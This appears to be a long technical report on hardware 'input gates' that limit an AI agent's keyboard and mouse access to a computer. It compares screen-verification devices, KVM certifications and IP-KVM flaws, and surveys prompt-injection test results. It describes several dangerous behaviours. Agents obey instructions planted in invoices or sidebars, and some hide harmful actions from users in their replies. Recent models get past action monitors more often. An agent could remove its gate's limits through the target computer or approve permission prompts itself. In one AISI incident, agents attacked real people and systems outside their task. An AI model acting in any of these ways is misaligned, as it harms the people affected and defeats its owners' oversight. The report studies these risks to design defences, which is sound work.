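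Such a proxy needs a rule for every application it protects, and someone has to update the rule when the application changes. It can read encrypted traffic only if the target accepts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the connection. Gyrus cannot easily support applications that send text in a proprietary or complicated format.

### Why a record of the keys is not enough

IntegriKey uses an external device to sign what a person types. A remote server compares the signed input with what the browser submits, so malware cannot simply substitute another value. *ProtectIOn* (Dhar, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by some of the same researchers, explains how a compromised computer can get around this. The person types 100, but the computer displays only 10. Thinking they missed a key, the person types another zero. The device has now signed 1000, and the server accepts it.

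Dhar and colleagues conclude that a system cannot protect input unless it also protects what the user sees. They found a related problem in Fidelius, a system that protected the keyboard but not the mouse. A compromised computer could generate a click on the submit button while the person was still filling in a form. A system must therefore protect both the keyboard and the mouse.

Both conclusions also apply to an input gate. An agent relies on the picture it receives, so a false label can make it enter a correct value in the wrong place. A rule for the mouse is incomplete if the keyboard can operate the same button, as in the expenses form.

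ProtectIOn uses a device that sits between a computer and its monitor, keyboard and mouse. It works as follows:

1. A remote service sends a signed description of a form, including its boxes, labels and buttons.
2. The browser displays the description as a QR code.
3. The device checks the signature and draws the form over the code.
4. While the person uses the form, the device handles the keyboard and mouse input itself and displays what the person types.
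5. When the person clicks OK, the device signs the completed form and sends it to the service through the computer.

The prototype cost about $140. It delayed keyboard input by 170 microseconds, mouse input by 250 microseconds and the picture by 21.76 milliseconds. These delays are much shorter than HIDAgent's pauses between commands, so they would hardly affect an agent.

The device also has to follow the pointer across the screen. It estimates the pointer's position from the mouse's movements, then searches a small part of the picture around that point. This worked in 99.7% of 4,196 captured frames, and the errors occurred when the pointer was partly off the screen. The same method could help an input gate enforce a permitted area when the mouse reports movements rather than positions. But the accuracy figure does not cover an agent trying to make the tracking fail, so the gate should refuse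 clicks whenever it loses the pointer.

### Giving the gate a form it can interpret

ProtectIOn comes closest to closing the semantic gap because its device has a label for every box on a form. It can record a value as the amount of a claim, where a simple gate would record only digits. The device can also check each entry against a pattern included in the form's description.

An input gate could use this to enforce a limit that depends on what the input means. For example, the owner could set it to accept amounts of no more than three digits, and the gate would then refuse to submit a claim for 2000. The expenses system could apply the same limit, but it would normally apply to everyone using that account, not just the agent.

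This would require changes to ProtectIOn. Its device passes input through normally outside the protected form, so a device meant to limit an agent would have to block that input or restrict it in other ways. The agent would also need to see the video after the device adds the form, because the computer's own video signal shows only the QR code. The larger obstacle is that developers must mark the sensitive parts of their web pages and have their servers sign them, so the device could not protect an old expenses program that lacks this support.

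ProtectIOn also dims the rest of the screen while the person is using the protected form. Dhar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which dimming was effective against attempts to mislead users 98% of the time, compared with 69% without protection. These figures concern human attention and are weak evidence about AI agents. A gate could go further and remove everything outside the form from the screen image the agent receives, so that the agent could not follow instructions planted there.

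### Reading an ordinary screen

*IntegriScreen* (Sluganovic, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020) uses a phone instead of a device on the video cable. The phone's camera faces the computer's screen while a person fills in a web form, and an app on the phone reads the text. The phone and the browser each send the completed form to the server, which accepts it only if the two versions match.

The app monitors the form continuously rather than reading it once at the end, because malware could change an account number while the person was filling in the next box. It has a description of the correct layout and allows changes only in the currently highlighted box, so it can also detect a changed label, such as a different unit for a drug dose.

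In experiments with three mobile devices, the system detected more than 98% of the attacks. In a separate study, most of the remaining attacks were noticed by the 15 participants. As with Gyrus, however, a misdirected agent could pass the main check, because the submitted form would match the screen.

The continuous monitoring would be more useful in an input gate, which could hold back a key press unless the correct box was highlighted and the rest of the form matched its description. The gate could also take an exact picture from the video cable, which would avoid the problems of a camera at an angle.

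Even a similar detection rate might not be enough against an agent that can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, 50 attempts would give about a 64% chance of at least one success. A gate should therefore block the agent after an alarm until a person investigates.

A simpler version of this idea already exists for AI agents in *kvmctl*, a small open-source tool for controlling KVM devices. It can click on a word that an agent has found in a screenshot. It first takes a new screenshot, and does not click if the word has disappeared or the match is ambiguous. This could prevent mistakes when the screen changes between the agent's decision and its click. The developers have tested these text-recognition commands only with prepared test data, not on a live machine.

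The tool does not determine whether the agent should click on that word. It also runs on the control side, and its confirmation is a command option, so an agent that can run commands could add it. The same check would be stronger inside a gate with a list of permitted labels that only the owner could change. The gate could allow a click on "Save draft" and block one on "Submit", wherever the buttons appeared.

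### The cost of a larger checker

A gate that reads the screen needs much more software than one that handles only keys and coordinates. Dhar and colleagues counted the lines of code in their prototype:

| Part of the prototype | Lines of code |
|---|---:|
| USB input | 893 |
| Video capture and overlay | 1,911 |
| Cryptography | 3,500 |
| Small Linux system | 121,899 |

The USB code is short enough to examine in full, as Anderson's third condition for a reference monitor requires. The complete system is more than 140 times as long, mostly because of Linux, so verifying it would be a much larger job. It is still far shorter than the browsers the researchers measured, which have more than 20 million lines each.

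Not-a-Bot shows the same difficulty. The program that signs messages has fewer than 500 lines, but it relies on about 30,000 lines of trusted code in all. Gummadi and colleagues kept the total that low only by removing everything they did not need. A standard version of the underlying system would have brought it to more than 5 million lines, most of them device drivers.

ProtectIOn also looks for QR codes and the shape of a pointer, so it avoids the hardest part of reading a screen, which is interpreting ordinary text and buttons. Sluganovic and colleagues found that a simple attempt to read all the text on a large part of the screen processed less than one frame every two seconds and missed significant parts of the text. They got better results by requiring web forms to follow a set of design rules.

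Today's AI models can interpret an ordinary screen far better, but nobody can verify a large model by reading its code. A checker based on such a model might also follow the same planted instruction that misdirected the agent. Dhar and colleagues rejected a design based on screenshots partly because specially made images can fool recognition software. They also pointed out that a compromised computer could show the correct form just long enough for a screenshot. An agent that could run its own programs on the target computer might be able to do the same.

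One way to limit this risk is to keep the screen reader separate from the gate. The small gate would enforce the fixed limits on keys, clicks and speed, and the screen reader could only make the gate refuse further requests. If the screen reader made a mistake or an attacker took control of it, it might let a harmful click through or block useful work, but it could not send its own input or remove the gate's fixed limits.

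## Whether the device itself can be trusted

An input gate can enforce limits only if it works as its designer intended and attackers can't change it. Governments have faced a similar problem with switches that let one keyboard control computers on both a secret network and an ordinary one, and evaluators have examined some of these switches in detail, including their circuit diagrams. Researchers have found serious flaws in cheap IP-KVMs, which do much the same job as the hardware in HIDAgent.

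### Starlight's keyboard switch and data diode

People who work on a secret network often also need a less secret one, such as the internet. Starlight, which Australia's defence science agency began developing in the early 1990s, lets them use both from one desk. According to DST Group's *Starlight*, the agency's own history of the project, more than 4,500 of the devices were in daily use by October 2002. The company Tenix sold the system as the Interactive Link.

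The system has two main parts. A keyboard switch connects the user's keyboard and mouse to one network or the other. A data diode is a one-way link that carries data only from the less secret network to the secret one. Together they let someone on the secret network use a program on the less secret one:

1. The user presses a button to put the switch in low mode, and an indicator on the switch confirms the change.
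2. The switch sends keystrokes and mouse movements to a server on the less secret network, where the program runs.
3. The server sends the program's display through the diode to the secret network.
4. The program appears in a window on the user's usual screen.

The diode carries nothing back, not even an acknowledgement that data has arrived, so malicious software on the secret network cannot use it to send information out. The keyboard switch has a path to the less secret network, but only for what the user types and clicks in low mode.

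The expenses example has the same layout, with keystrokes going to another computer and that computer's screen image coming back. But Starlight protects the operator's side by keeping secrets from reaching the other computer, whereas an input gate has to protect the other computer from the operator.

### What the 2005 certificates cover

According to DST Group, in 2005 the Interactive Link became the first security device to reach Evaluation Assurance Level 7 (EAL7). EAL7 is the top level in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The levels measure how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product, not how many threats it resists.

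The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees such evaluations in the United States, issued more specific certification reports. *Validation Report Tenix Datagate, Inc. Interactive Link Data Diode Device Version 2.1* (2005) lists EAL7 for the diode alone. *Validation Report Tenix Defence Pty Ltd Interactive Link Version 5.1* (2005), issued 11 days earlier, lists EAL5 for the whole product, including the keyboard switch. An evaluation of the whole product at EAL7 was still under way in August 2005.

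The EAL7 certificate is therefore evidence about a one-way link, not about a device that handles keystrokes. The diode was also easier to evaluate because it consists entirely of hardware, while the keyboard switch also contains firmware. The testing laboratory found the diode so simple that it added no functional tests to the developer's own.

To reach EAL7, the developers had to prove mathematically that the design met its security objectives, and the Australian agency produced the proofs. The security policy for the Interactive Link was non-interference, which NIAP explains with two copies of the same machine. Both copies receive the same inputs from the less secret side, while their secret sides may receive anything at all. The policy holds if the outputs on the less secret side are always the same. If L stands for the inputs from the less secret side, H₁ and H₂ for any two sets of inputs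 from the secret side, and O for what someone on the less secret side can observe, then

O(L, H₁) = O(L, H₂).

An observer on the less secret side therefore learns nothing about the secret side, because nothing that happens there changes what they see.

A proof about a design does not cover mistakes in building it. Walsh's *Developing a CC EAL7 Multi-Level Security Capability*, a presentation by the manufacturer, lists the match between the formal model and the less formal design documents as an issue in the evaluation. Evaluators also checked the finished keyboard switch by studying its circuit diagrams and firmware, running the developer's tests at points inside the device as well as at its ports, and trying to break its security.

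Non-interference does not stop a user from typing a secret in low mode, because those keystrokes count as input to the less secret side. NIAP's evaluation assumed that users would not be hostile and would stop typing secret data before they pressed the button. The system's US patent, *Method and means for interconnecting different security level networks*, makes the same assumption and acknowledges that access to both networks gives users more opportunity to transfer information improperly, by accident or on purpose.

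A misdirected agent in the user's place would break this assumption. It could copy a secret from one window into another by typing it, and the Interactive Link would pass on the keystrokes as designed.

The evaluators also did not assess whether the less secret side could corrupt data on the secret side or stop that side from working. An agent's owner worries about this kind of harm, because an agent can do damage without revealing any secret, for example by deleting a file or submitting a false expense claim. The diode passes data to the secret side without examining it, so it would not prevent such damage.

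Even the EAL5 certificate depended on a component outside the evaluation, the user's keyboard. If a keyboard kept recent keystrokes in its memory for too long, secret text could reach the wrong network after the user pressed the button. The evaluators tested several keyboards, though only from the outside, and all of them cleared their memory well within the required time. NIAP left users to judge the risk of any particular keyboard.

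The certificate for the whole Interactive Link expired in September 2012, according to sec-certs, a database of security certificates. But BAE Systems' *ILink* describes a current product range that includes the data diode and software for sending common types of data through it.

### The US profile for keyboard switches

NIAP's *Protection Profile for Peripheral Sharing Device* (version 4.0, 2019) lists security requirements for KVM switches and similar hardware. Evaluators still use it. The Swedish certification body CSEC certified a switch made by MilDef against it in November 2025.

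That certificate is at EAL1, the lowest level, with three additions. A year earlier, Sweden had certified the set of requirements itself at the same level, as recorded in FMV's *PP-Configuration for Peripheral Sharing Device, Keyboard/Mouse Devices, User Authentication Devices* (2024). Evaluators examine these switches more closely than EAL1 alone would suggest, because NIAP also prescribes many specific tests. The examination is still much shallower than the one Starlight's diode went through.

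The profile also applies to single-computer devices, which NIAP calls isolators or filters. One example is a box in a conference room that protects whichever laptop someone plugs in. An isolator sits between a keyboard and a computer, so it is the certified device most similar to an input gate.

Many of the profile's requirements would suit a gate. The device must have no wireless connection and no undeclared ports. It must test itself when it starts and disable all its connections if a test fails. No data may pass through it while it is off, and its case must show signs of any attempt to open it. The computers and keyboards plugged into it must not be able to access its firmware.

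The profile's ban on writing user data to permanent storage conflicts with a gate's purpose, because a gate that kept a lasting log of the agent's keystrokes would fail. Such a log could contain passwords, and anyone who stole the gate might be able to read them. A designer could reduce the risk by encrypting each entry so that only the owner can read it, but the gate would still not meet the profile.

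NIAP's *PP-Module for Keyboard/Mouse Devices* (2019) adds a requirement that the switch emulate a keyboard and mouse. The real keyboard's USB connection ends at the switch, and the computer detects only the switch's imitation. Evaluators can confirm this by unplugging the real devices and checking that the computer still lists a keyboard and mouse.

The switch must also reject cameras, printers, wireless adapters and any other device that the module does not permit. If a keyboard also contains a device of another type, the switch may block only that device or refuse the whole keyboard. A switch that serves several computers must erase keyboard data from its working memory whenever the user changes computers, so that text meant for one cannot appear on another.

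### Signals through the keyboard lights

NIAP requires data to flow only from the keyboard or mouse to the computer. The messages that control the Caps Lock, Num Lock and Scroll Lock lights go the other way, and a compromised computer could use them to send data a few bits at a time. A keyboard that stored this data could pass it to the next computer the user selected.

Three lights can represent three bits per message. At 100 messages a second, for example, they could carry 300 bits a second, or about 3.2 megabytes a day.

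A certified switch may show the state of Caps Lock on its own case, but it must not pass that information to the keyboard. NIAP's *Supporting Document Mandatory Technical Document PP-Module for Keyboard/Mouse Devices* (2019) explains how to test this. Software on the computer tries to turn the keyboard's lights on and off while the evaluator watches the keyboard and records the traffic on its cable. The lights must not change, and the recording must contain no traffic. A similar test uses a gaming mouse with programmable lights.

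Blocking this return path would make little difference to most agents, because they already receive the target's screen. In this example, one uncompressed screenshot at HIDAgent's resolution contains nearly twice as much data as the lights would carry in a day. Blocking the path matters more if a designer has filtered the video, perhaps to hide everything outside the expenses form, because the lights could carry some of the hidden information. It also matters if one typing device serves several targets in turn.

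The gate itself needs to read these messages, because whether the agent has typed a small or a capital letter depends on whether Caps Lock is on. It can use this information without passing it to the agent.

### Certified for a trusted user

Certification against this profile covers where information can flow when a trusted person is typing. NIAP assumes that users follow the rules and are each allowed to use every connected computer. It explicitly leaves control of access to those computers to the computers themselves and their networks, not the switch. NIAP's definition of a user includes a process acting for a person, so an agent could count as a user, but the profile would then assume that the agent was trustworthy.

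The module has an optional feature to detect devices that change type after connecting, as a reprogrammed flash drive might. NIAP acknowledges that this feature "cannot prevent malicious devices that use an authorized HID-class". A certified switch would therefore accept an agent's typing device and pass on its keystrokes.

There is also less evidence that devices meet the requirement that matters most for an input gate, which is that connected computers cannot access the firmware. Evaluators check the manufacturer's documented claims about access, and NIAP prescribes no specific test for it. That may be enough for a switch with a trusted user, but an agent's owner would want someone to try to access the firmware from a connected computer.

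A certified isolator could still be useful between a gate and its target. If someone took control of the gate, the isolator would stop the gate from presenting itself to the target as a drive or network adapter. It would also block the return path through the lights. The isolator doesn't limit keys, clicks or speed, so it would not replace the gate's limits on them.

### Flaws in cheap IP-KVMs

A normal IP-KVM cannot meet NIAP's profile, because its purpose is to make a keyboard and screen available over a network. The cheapest models are small Linux computers. Ullrich noted in *Risks of OOB Access via IP KVM Devices* (January 2026) that a basic Sipeed NanoKVM cost as little as $30, and warned that any device of this kind can intercept keystrokes and video.

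In March 2026, the security company Eclypsium published nine flaws in IP-KVMs from four vendors. Eclypsium's *Your KVM is the Weak Link* describes them as failures of basic security, not exotic bugs that took months to find. They fall into six groups:

| Type of flaw | Products | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts updates without proof that they come from the vendor | GL.iNet Comet, JetKVM | Fixed in both |
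| Allows unlimited password guesses | GL.iNet Comet, JetKVM | Fixed in both |
| Leaves a sensitive function open without a login | Angeet ES3, Sipeed NanoKVM | Fixed in the NanoKVM; no fix for the ES3 at publication |
| Can be made to run an attacker's commands | Angeet ES3 | No fix at publication |
| Gives full control to anyone who connects to its circuit board | GL.iNet Comet | Fixed |
| Fails to verify the security certificates it receives at first start | GL.iNet Comet | Fixed |

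The Angeet flaw in the third group was the most serious, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyone who could reach the device over the network could write files to it.

The update flaws are the most relevant to an input gate. Eclypsium found that three of the four devices did not check firmware for a cryptographic signature. The Comet and the JetKVM instead compared each update with a hash, a short value calculated from the file. The comparison detects accidental damage, but anyone who can replace both the file and the hash can make an altered update pass. An attacker would need the vendor's private key to forge a signature.

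Most vendors have since issued fixes. Eclypsium credits JetKVM with adding signature checks. GL.iNet's *Security Advisories (Vulnerabilities and CVEs) April 15 2026* (2026) lists firmware that resolves all four Comet flaws, including two still open when Eclypsium published. It also lists a fix for a problem found by another researcher, in which a device stayed linked to a user's account after a reset, a particular concern for anyone buying a second-hand KVM.

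The fixes protect only devices whose owners install them, and many owners leave these devices open to attack. Eclypsium reports that 1,611 were directly reachable from the internet in January 2026, compared with 404 that the company runZero found in June 2025. Some of that increase may reflect higher sales. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a service that can scan KVM firmware, but the vendors' fixes confirm most of its findings.

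These results do not cover Sipeed's agent-oriented NanoKVM Go, which came out later. But turning an existing IP-KVM into an input gate would probably mean removing or replacing much of its software.

### Who can change the gate

Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof applies to both the gate's program and its settings. Signed updates protect only the program. If the owner manages the gate from the control computer and saves the password there, an agent that can run programs on that computer may be able to log in and switch off the limits without exploiting any flaw.

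The owner should therefore manage the gate from a third computer or with physical controls on the gate itself. NIAP's rules for switches with adjustable settings are a reasonable minimum. They allow only authorised administrators to change the settings, after identifying themselves, and require the switch to record what they do. For an agent's gate, the administrator's password must also be kept where the agent cannot read it.

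The manufacturer may be able to change the device too. Ullrich reports that the NanoKVM downloads firmware updates from Sipeed's servers in China and sends some information about its status with each request. Neither is unusual for a consumer device. But if a gate installed updates automatically, the limits it enforces would depend on the security of those servers as well as on the company's intentions.

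The safest gate in this respect would have no way to accept updates. But its owner would have to replace it if anyone found a serious flaw, and researchers found serious flaws in all four products Eclypsium tested. A compromise would be to accept only signed updates, and only through a separate port that the owner never connects to either computer. The gate should also refuse older versions, because a signed but outdated update could bring back a flaw the manufacturer had already fixed.

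Physical access to the switch also needs limits, because someone who wanted to misuse the agent could open the case or replace the device, even though the agent itself cannot. NIAP requires each switch to carry a tamper-evident label with a unique identifier, and the manufacturer must keep a list of these identifiers so that buyers can detect a substitute.

NIAP's profile allows computers to have other keyboards that bypass the switch, which makes sense when the aim is to protect information passing through the switch. The Interactive Link has a stricter rule, that no other connection may join the two networks, and an input-only arrangement needs the same rule.

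### How much code the gate runs

Anderson also required a reference monitor to be small enough for complete analysis. The nine flaws that Eclypsium reported were in updates, logins, network setup and maintenance functions, not in the code that produces keystrokes. This suggests that a designer can avoid many flaws by leaving those functions out, though it does not prove that the keystroke code was sound.

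A gate that also processes video may still need Linux. One way to contain the risk is to run Linux on top of a much smaller kernel such as seL4, whose code researchers have verified mathematically. According to *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, it is infeasible to formally verify a Linux system with millions of lines of code. But the proof about seL4 makes it possible to calculate the most that such a system could affect.

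A designer could use this approach to isolate an input gate's video software from its key filter on a single processor, but would still have to configure the separation correctly.

Security researchers have tried something similar for secret networks. Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security* reports that in 2014 the group and the Australian agency that developed Starlight began building a device on seL4 to connect networks of different secrecy. The group notes that its proofs about information flow do not cover timing channels, in which a program reveals information through how long its operations take.

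### Attacks from the target computer

A gate is connected to two computers, and an attack could come from either one. *Peripheral Instinct* (Trampert, Hetterich et al., 2025) studies attacks that start on a computer and change the device plugged into it. It examines features in Chrome and related browsers that let websites communicate directly with USB and other devices once the user gives permission. Manufacturers had generally assumed that their devices would receive instructions only from a trustworthy computer, but these features let a malicious website send them too.

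Researchers tested 22 models of keyboards, mice and similar devices from 15 vendors. All of them accepted lasting changes to their settings, such as which keys a button sends. Such a change can be enough to make an ordinary mouse type commands. Some other devices accepted entirely new firmware, so an attacker could make a device that was never meant for typing act as a keyboard.

Signed firmware would have prevented some of these attacks. Logitech introduced it for one of its wireless receivers in 2019, after earlier researchers reported flaws. Receivers with older firmware still accepted any replacement firmware until their owners updated them. Signatures also don't protect settings that the manufacturer meant users to change.

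Changes to the settings are hard to detect because the device still identifies itself to the computer as before. Trampert and colleagues point out that this evades many defences against BadUSB, which look for a device that presents itself as something new. Most of the changes also remain after the user unplugs the device.

An input gate's cable to the target needs as much protection as its cable to the control computer. The agent can operate programs on the target, so it may be able to reach the gate through that cable too. If the gate accepted new settings or firmware that way, the agent might be able to remove its own limits. A browser's permission request would be a weak safeguard, because the agent controls the mouse and could approve the request itself.

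Trampert and colleagues propose that browsers give websites access only to devices that signal that they support such access. Their change to Chromium, the software behind Chrome, took one line of code. An input gate would never send that signal, so websites could not communicate with it. But other programs on the target could still send data to the gate, because the proposal applies only to browsers.

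The gate therefore has to protect itself. It should respond only to the few requests that a basic keyboard and mouse must answer, and its program should be stored in memory that the target cannot rewrite. A designer could also use two processors, one to apply the rules and keep the log and a second to communicate with the target, with a one-way link between them like Starlight's diode. An attack from the target could then not change the rules or the log. It could still take over the second processor and send forbidden keys, so that processor's program would need to be checked as carefully as the rules.

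## What an agent can still do through permitted input

An agent can do great harm with only a few keystrokes, because the effect of a keystroke depends on the computer that receives it. This is true even if the input gate works as designed, the agent cannot alter it, and every keystroke the gate passes obeys the owner's rules.

### How a short input can have a large effect

On a general-purpose computer, an agent can run a program by typing it into a script editor or a command window. The gate passes those keystrokes just as it passes a comment typed into the expenses form, because both use the same keys.

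Often the agent does not have to type the program, because the target already has it or can download it. A rate limit on the gate caps the information the agent sends, but it does not slow a download, which reaches the target through the target's own network connection.

A rate limit caps how many outcomes the agent can choose between, but it doesn't limit how large the effect of any one outcome can be. A click on "Yes" or "No" selects one of two outcomes, whether the question is about saving a draft or deleting ten thousand records.

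An agent's input can also have effects that continue after the input stops. A few clicks are enough for routine tasks such as scheduling a weekly report, sharing a folder with a supplier or forwarding email. If an agent sets up one of these by mistake, it stays in force even if someone unplugs the agent's keyboard. The gate's log ends with the last click, so it doesn't show what the target did afterwards.

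Saved logins also let the agent use accounts whose passwords it doesn't know. If the owner's browser is already signed in to the payroll system, for example, the agent can use that system even if the gate refuses to type passwords.

A gate that checks one key press or click at a time also misses harm that comes from a series of steps that each look harmless. In tests by Jones and colleagues, steps like these let an outsider's code run. The gate could store earlier events and look for known patterns, but most desktop tasks can be done in several ways, so a list of patterns would miss many harmful sequences.

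### One device on two computers

The target matters, which is easiest to see when the same agent is connected through the same gate to two different computers. The gate passes ten key presses a second to each.

One computer is a form-filling terminal, locked down like an airport check-in kiosk, and the other is an ordinary desktop whose owner uses an administrator account.

| | Locked kiosk | Desktop with administrator rights |
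|---|---|---|
| What the agent can open | The expenses form | Any program on the computer |
| What typed text can become | An entry in the form | An entry, a command or a program |
| What can continue after the typing stops | The processing of submitted claims | Programs, scheduled jobs and changed settings |
| What the computer can reach | The expenses system | The internet and the office network |
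| Which logins it holds | One expenses account | Every account the owner has left open |

Suppose a claim takes 60 key presses, and the expenses system accepts at most five claims a day from the kiosk's account, none above $200. The agent can then falsely claim at most 5 × $200 = $1,000 a day. Removing the gate's speed limit would not change this figure, and neither would slowing the gate to one key press a second, since five claims would still take only five minutes.

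Nobody can work out a comparable figure for the desktop. At one key press a second, the agent can type 300 keys in five minutes, which is enough to install a program. The damage then depends on what that program does and what the desktop can access.

The limit on harm therefore comes mostly from the target. The kiosk resembles the database query system that Anderson thought even an insecure computer could support, because its users can fill in a form but cannot program. But the kiosk has to be properly locked. If a help page in the expenses program can open a web browser, the kiosk becomes much more like the desktop. A locked kiosk also can't be used for any other work.

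Separate keyboard-and-mouse hardware still helps on a locked kiosk, because an agent can work through a USB plug and a video cable without any change to the kiosk's restrictions. The owner would have to loosen those restrictions to install an agent on the kiosk itself, since it would need its own software with permission to capture the screen and generate input.

### Instructions on the screen

The agent chooses its input based on what the screen shows, so anyone who can put text there may be able to influence what it types. For instance, a supplier's invoice could contain a line telling AI assistants to enter a different amount. If the agent obeys, the gate receives ordinary digits, just as it would for the correct amount. Chen and colleagues point out that the user's wishes, harmless page content and deceptive text can all reach an agent in the same stream of observations.

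Working from a video signal gives an agent one small advantage, because text that is in a web page's code but not on the display does not reach it. But Jones and colleagues warn that text in the picture gets past filters that inspect only a page's code or raw text. An agent behind a capture cable receives everything as a picture, so its owner needs a defence that works on images.

*RiOSWorld*, a 2025 conference paper by Yang, Shao and colleagues, tested how agents behave when a task contains a risk. It gave ten models 492 tasks in virtual machines connected to the internet. The models worked with screenshots and could use the mouse and keyboard. In 254 of the tasks, the danger came from the environment, such as a phishing site or a pop-up that appeared partway through.

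The researchers measured two things. A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether it intended to do the unsafe thing. Fixed rules then checked whether it had succeeded, for example by testing whether a harmful file had arrived in a particular folder. The averages across the ten models were high:

| Risk in the surroundings | Agent intended the unsafe act | Agent completed it |
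|---|---:|---:|
| Phishing website | 99.2% | 83.7% |
| Phishing email | 95.8% | 41.0% |
| Pop-up or advertisement | 90.3% | 57.2% |
| Text placed to steer the agent | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| Account fraud | 84.9% | 20.5% |
| Test meant to keep out bots | 74.6% | 37.5% |

These figures do not measure how often agents go wrong in everyday use, because Yang and colleagues ran candidate tasks repeatedly and favoured those that often triggered the risk. They also made some risks easier to trigger because the agents of the time were not very capable. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

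The gap between the two columns still matters. If agents failed to complete unsafe acts mainly because they were clumsy, the much more skilful agents of 2026 would complete more of them, unless their developers had also made them more cautious.

In the other 238 tasks, the risk came from the user's own request. For example, a user tells an agent to upload code to a public site without noticing that the code contains private keys. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps when the request is plainly malicious. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Refusal training helps less with careless requests, and a gate cannot recognise a private key that the agent uploads with a click.

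### Newer tests of prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of results, from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to misdirect 13 models. In eight of the 41 scenarios, the model used a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The organisers built simple websites, such as booking systems and approval pages, and let participants place text in a sidebar, an advertisement or another spot that an outsider might control.

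In the computer-use scenarios, 3.13% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all types of scenario, the researchers found no significant link between a model's general ability and its resistance. The model's family and training seemed to matter more.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what had happened from the user in its final reply, so harmful actions were more common than successful attacks. Across all scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the scenario's requirement in roughly half of those. Because an agent's reply can hide what happened, this is another reason to keep a log on a separate device.

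Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is seldom true of real attackers. But the competition did not test multi-turn attacks, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Some of the researchers work for companies whose models were in the competition, though the results don't reflect well on any of those companies.

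An attacker who keeps trying prompt injection is much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, working through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached about 98% after only 20 attempts. The measured figure was lower, which suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, so an owner cannot predict the long-run risk from a single-attempt rate. No attack on the same model succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but the tasks and attacks were also different, so the environment may explain only part of the difference in results.

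Models released since then have resisted attacks much better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Opus 5 also reports that the model is better at operating computers.

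Those browser results are impressive, but some risk may remain. If the 129 scenarios were independent samples of what an agent might meet, a true failure rate of 2.3% would still produce no failures about one time in 20. The Decoder also notes that Anthropic's claim of near immunity applies to Anthropic's own software. Someone who connects the model to a USB device through other software may not have the same safeguards.

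A good result on one kind of test may not carry over to another. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, in Anthropic's own computer-use safety tests.

Owners might also want a second AI system to read the gate's log and raise an alarm. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when a monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones did.

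### Screens that are wrong or out of date

A screen can mislead an agent even if nobody has planted anything on it. Suppose the agent submits an expense claim and the page is slow to respond. The next picture still shows the completed form, so the agent concludes that the click missed and clicks again. The expenses system may now have two claims. The gate's rules allowed both clicks, and the agent was trying to do the right thing.

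An agent can also make the opposite mistake, taking a loading screen for success and moving on. *Aiden* lists this problem as unsolved, along with prompt injection.

Timing causes related errors. Jones and colleagues explain that agents generally plan from a screenshot and act without checking the screen again, so a window that opens in the meantime can receive a click meant for something else. Chen and colleagues give the example of a permission prompt that appears after the agent has planned. On a desktop with administrator rights, a click on such a prompt could approve an unwanted change.

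An input gate can make an agent more likely to act on an outdated view of the screen. If the model takes five seconds to choose a click and the gate holds the click for another two to give people time to react, the screen has had seven seconds to change before the click lands. The gate could reduce this problem by checking a new picture of the screen before it releases the click, as kvmctl does.

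Jones and colleagues add that agents do not check whether a button does what its label describes. Malicious software that has taken over the target computer could display false labels, and an agent that receives only the screen image would have nothing to check them against.

### Connections that bypass the device

Everything so far assumes that the agent can affect the target only through the gate. Many agents also have email, cloud storage or connections to office software, and any of these can let the agent bypass the gate. An agent with a cloud connector to the expenses system can submit a claim without sending a keystroke to the desktop. An agent with access to the owner's email account could instead ask a colleague to submit it.

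Existing tools often start from this position. In the instructions for AgentKVM, iamtwz invites users to paste a prompt into their AI agent, which then guides them through installing and configuring the tool. This is convenient, but a keyboard is unlikely to restrain an agent that helped set it up. If the agent can also run commands on the control computer, the USB device only gives it another tool.

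The video cable carries the target's screen to the control computer, and the information on it can leave from there through the control computer's own network connection. A firewall on the target cannot stop this. If the model runs in its developer's data centre, the screenshots have to go there for the agent to work. The owner therefore has to restrict the control computer's network as well as the target's.

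An agent can use a connection for more than its intended purpose, as an incident at AISI shows. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute gave agents internet access for a test of their hacking abilities, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people and systems outside their task.

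AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. Separate keyboard-and-mouse hardware would have made little difference, because the harm came through a connection the agents already had.

### Limits on the target and its network

Most published remedies for these problems restrict what the agent's input can reach. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist prompt injection is not enough, and call for systems that constrain what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions. For an agent that acts through a separate keyboard, the main measures are a restricted target, a filtered network and an account with few rights. These software and network limits work alongside the device.

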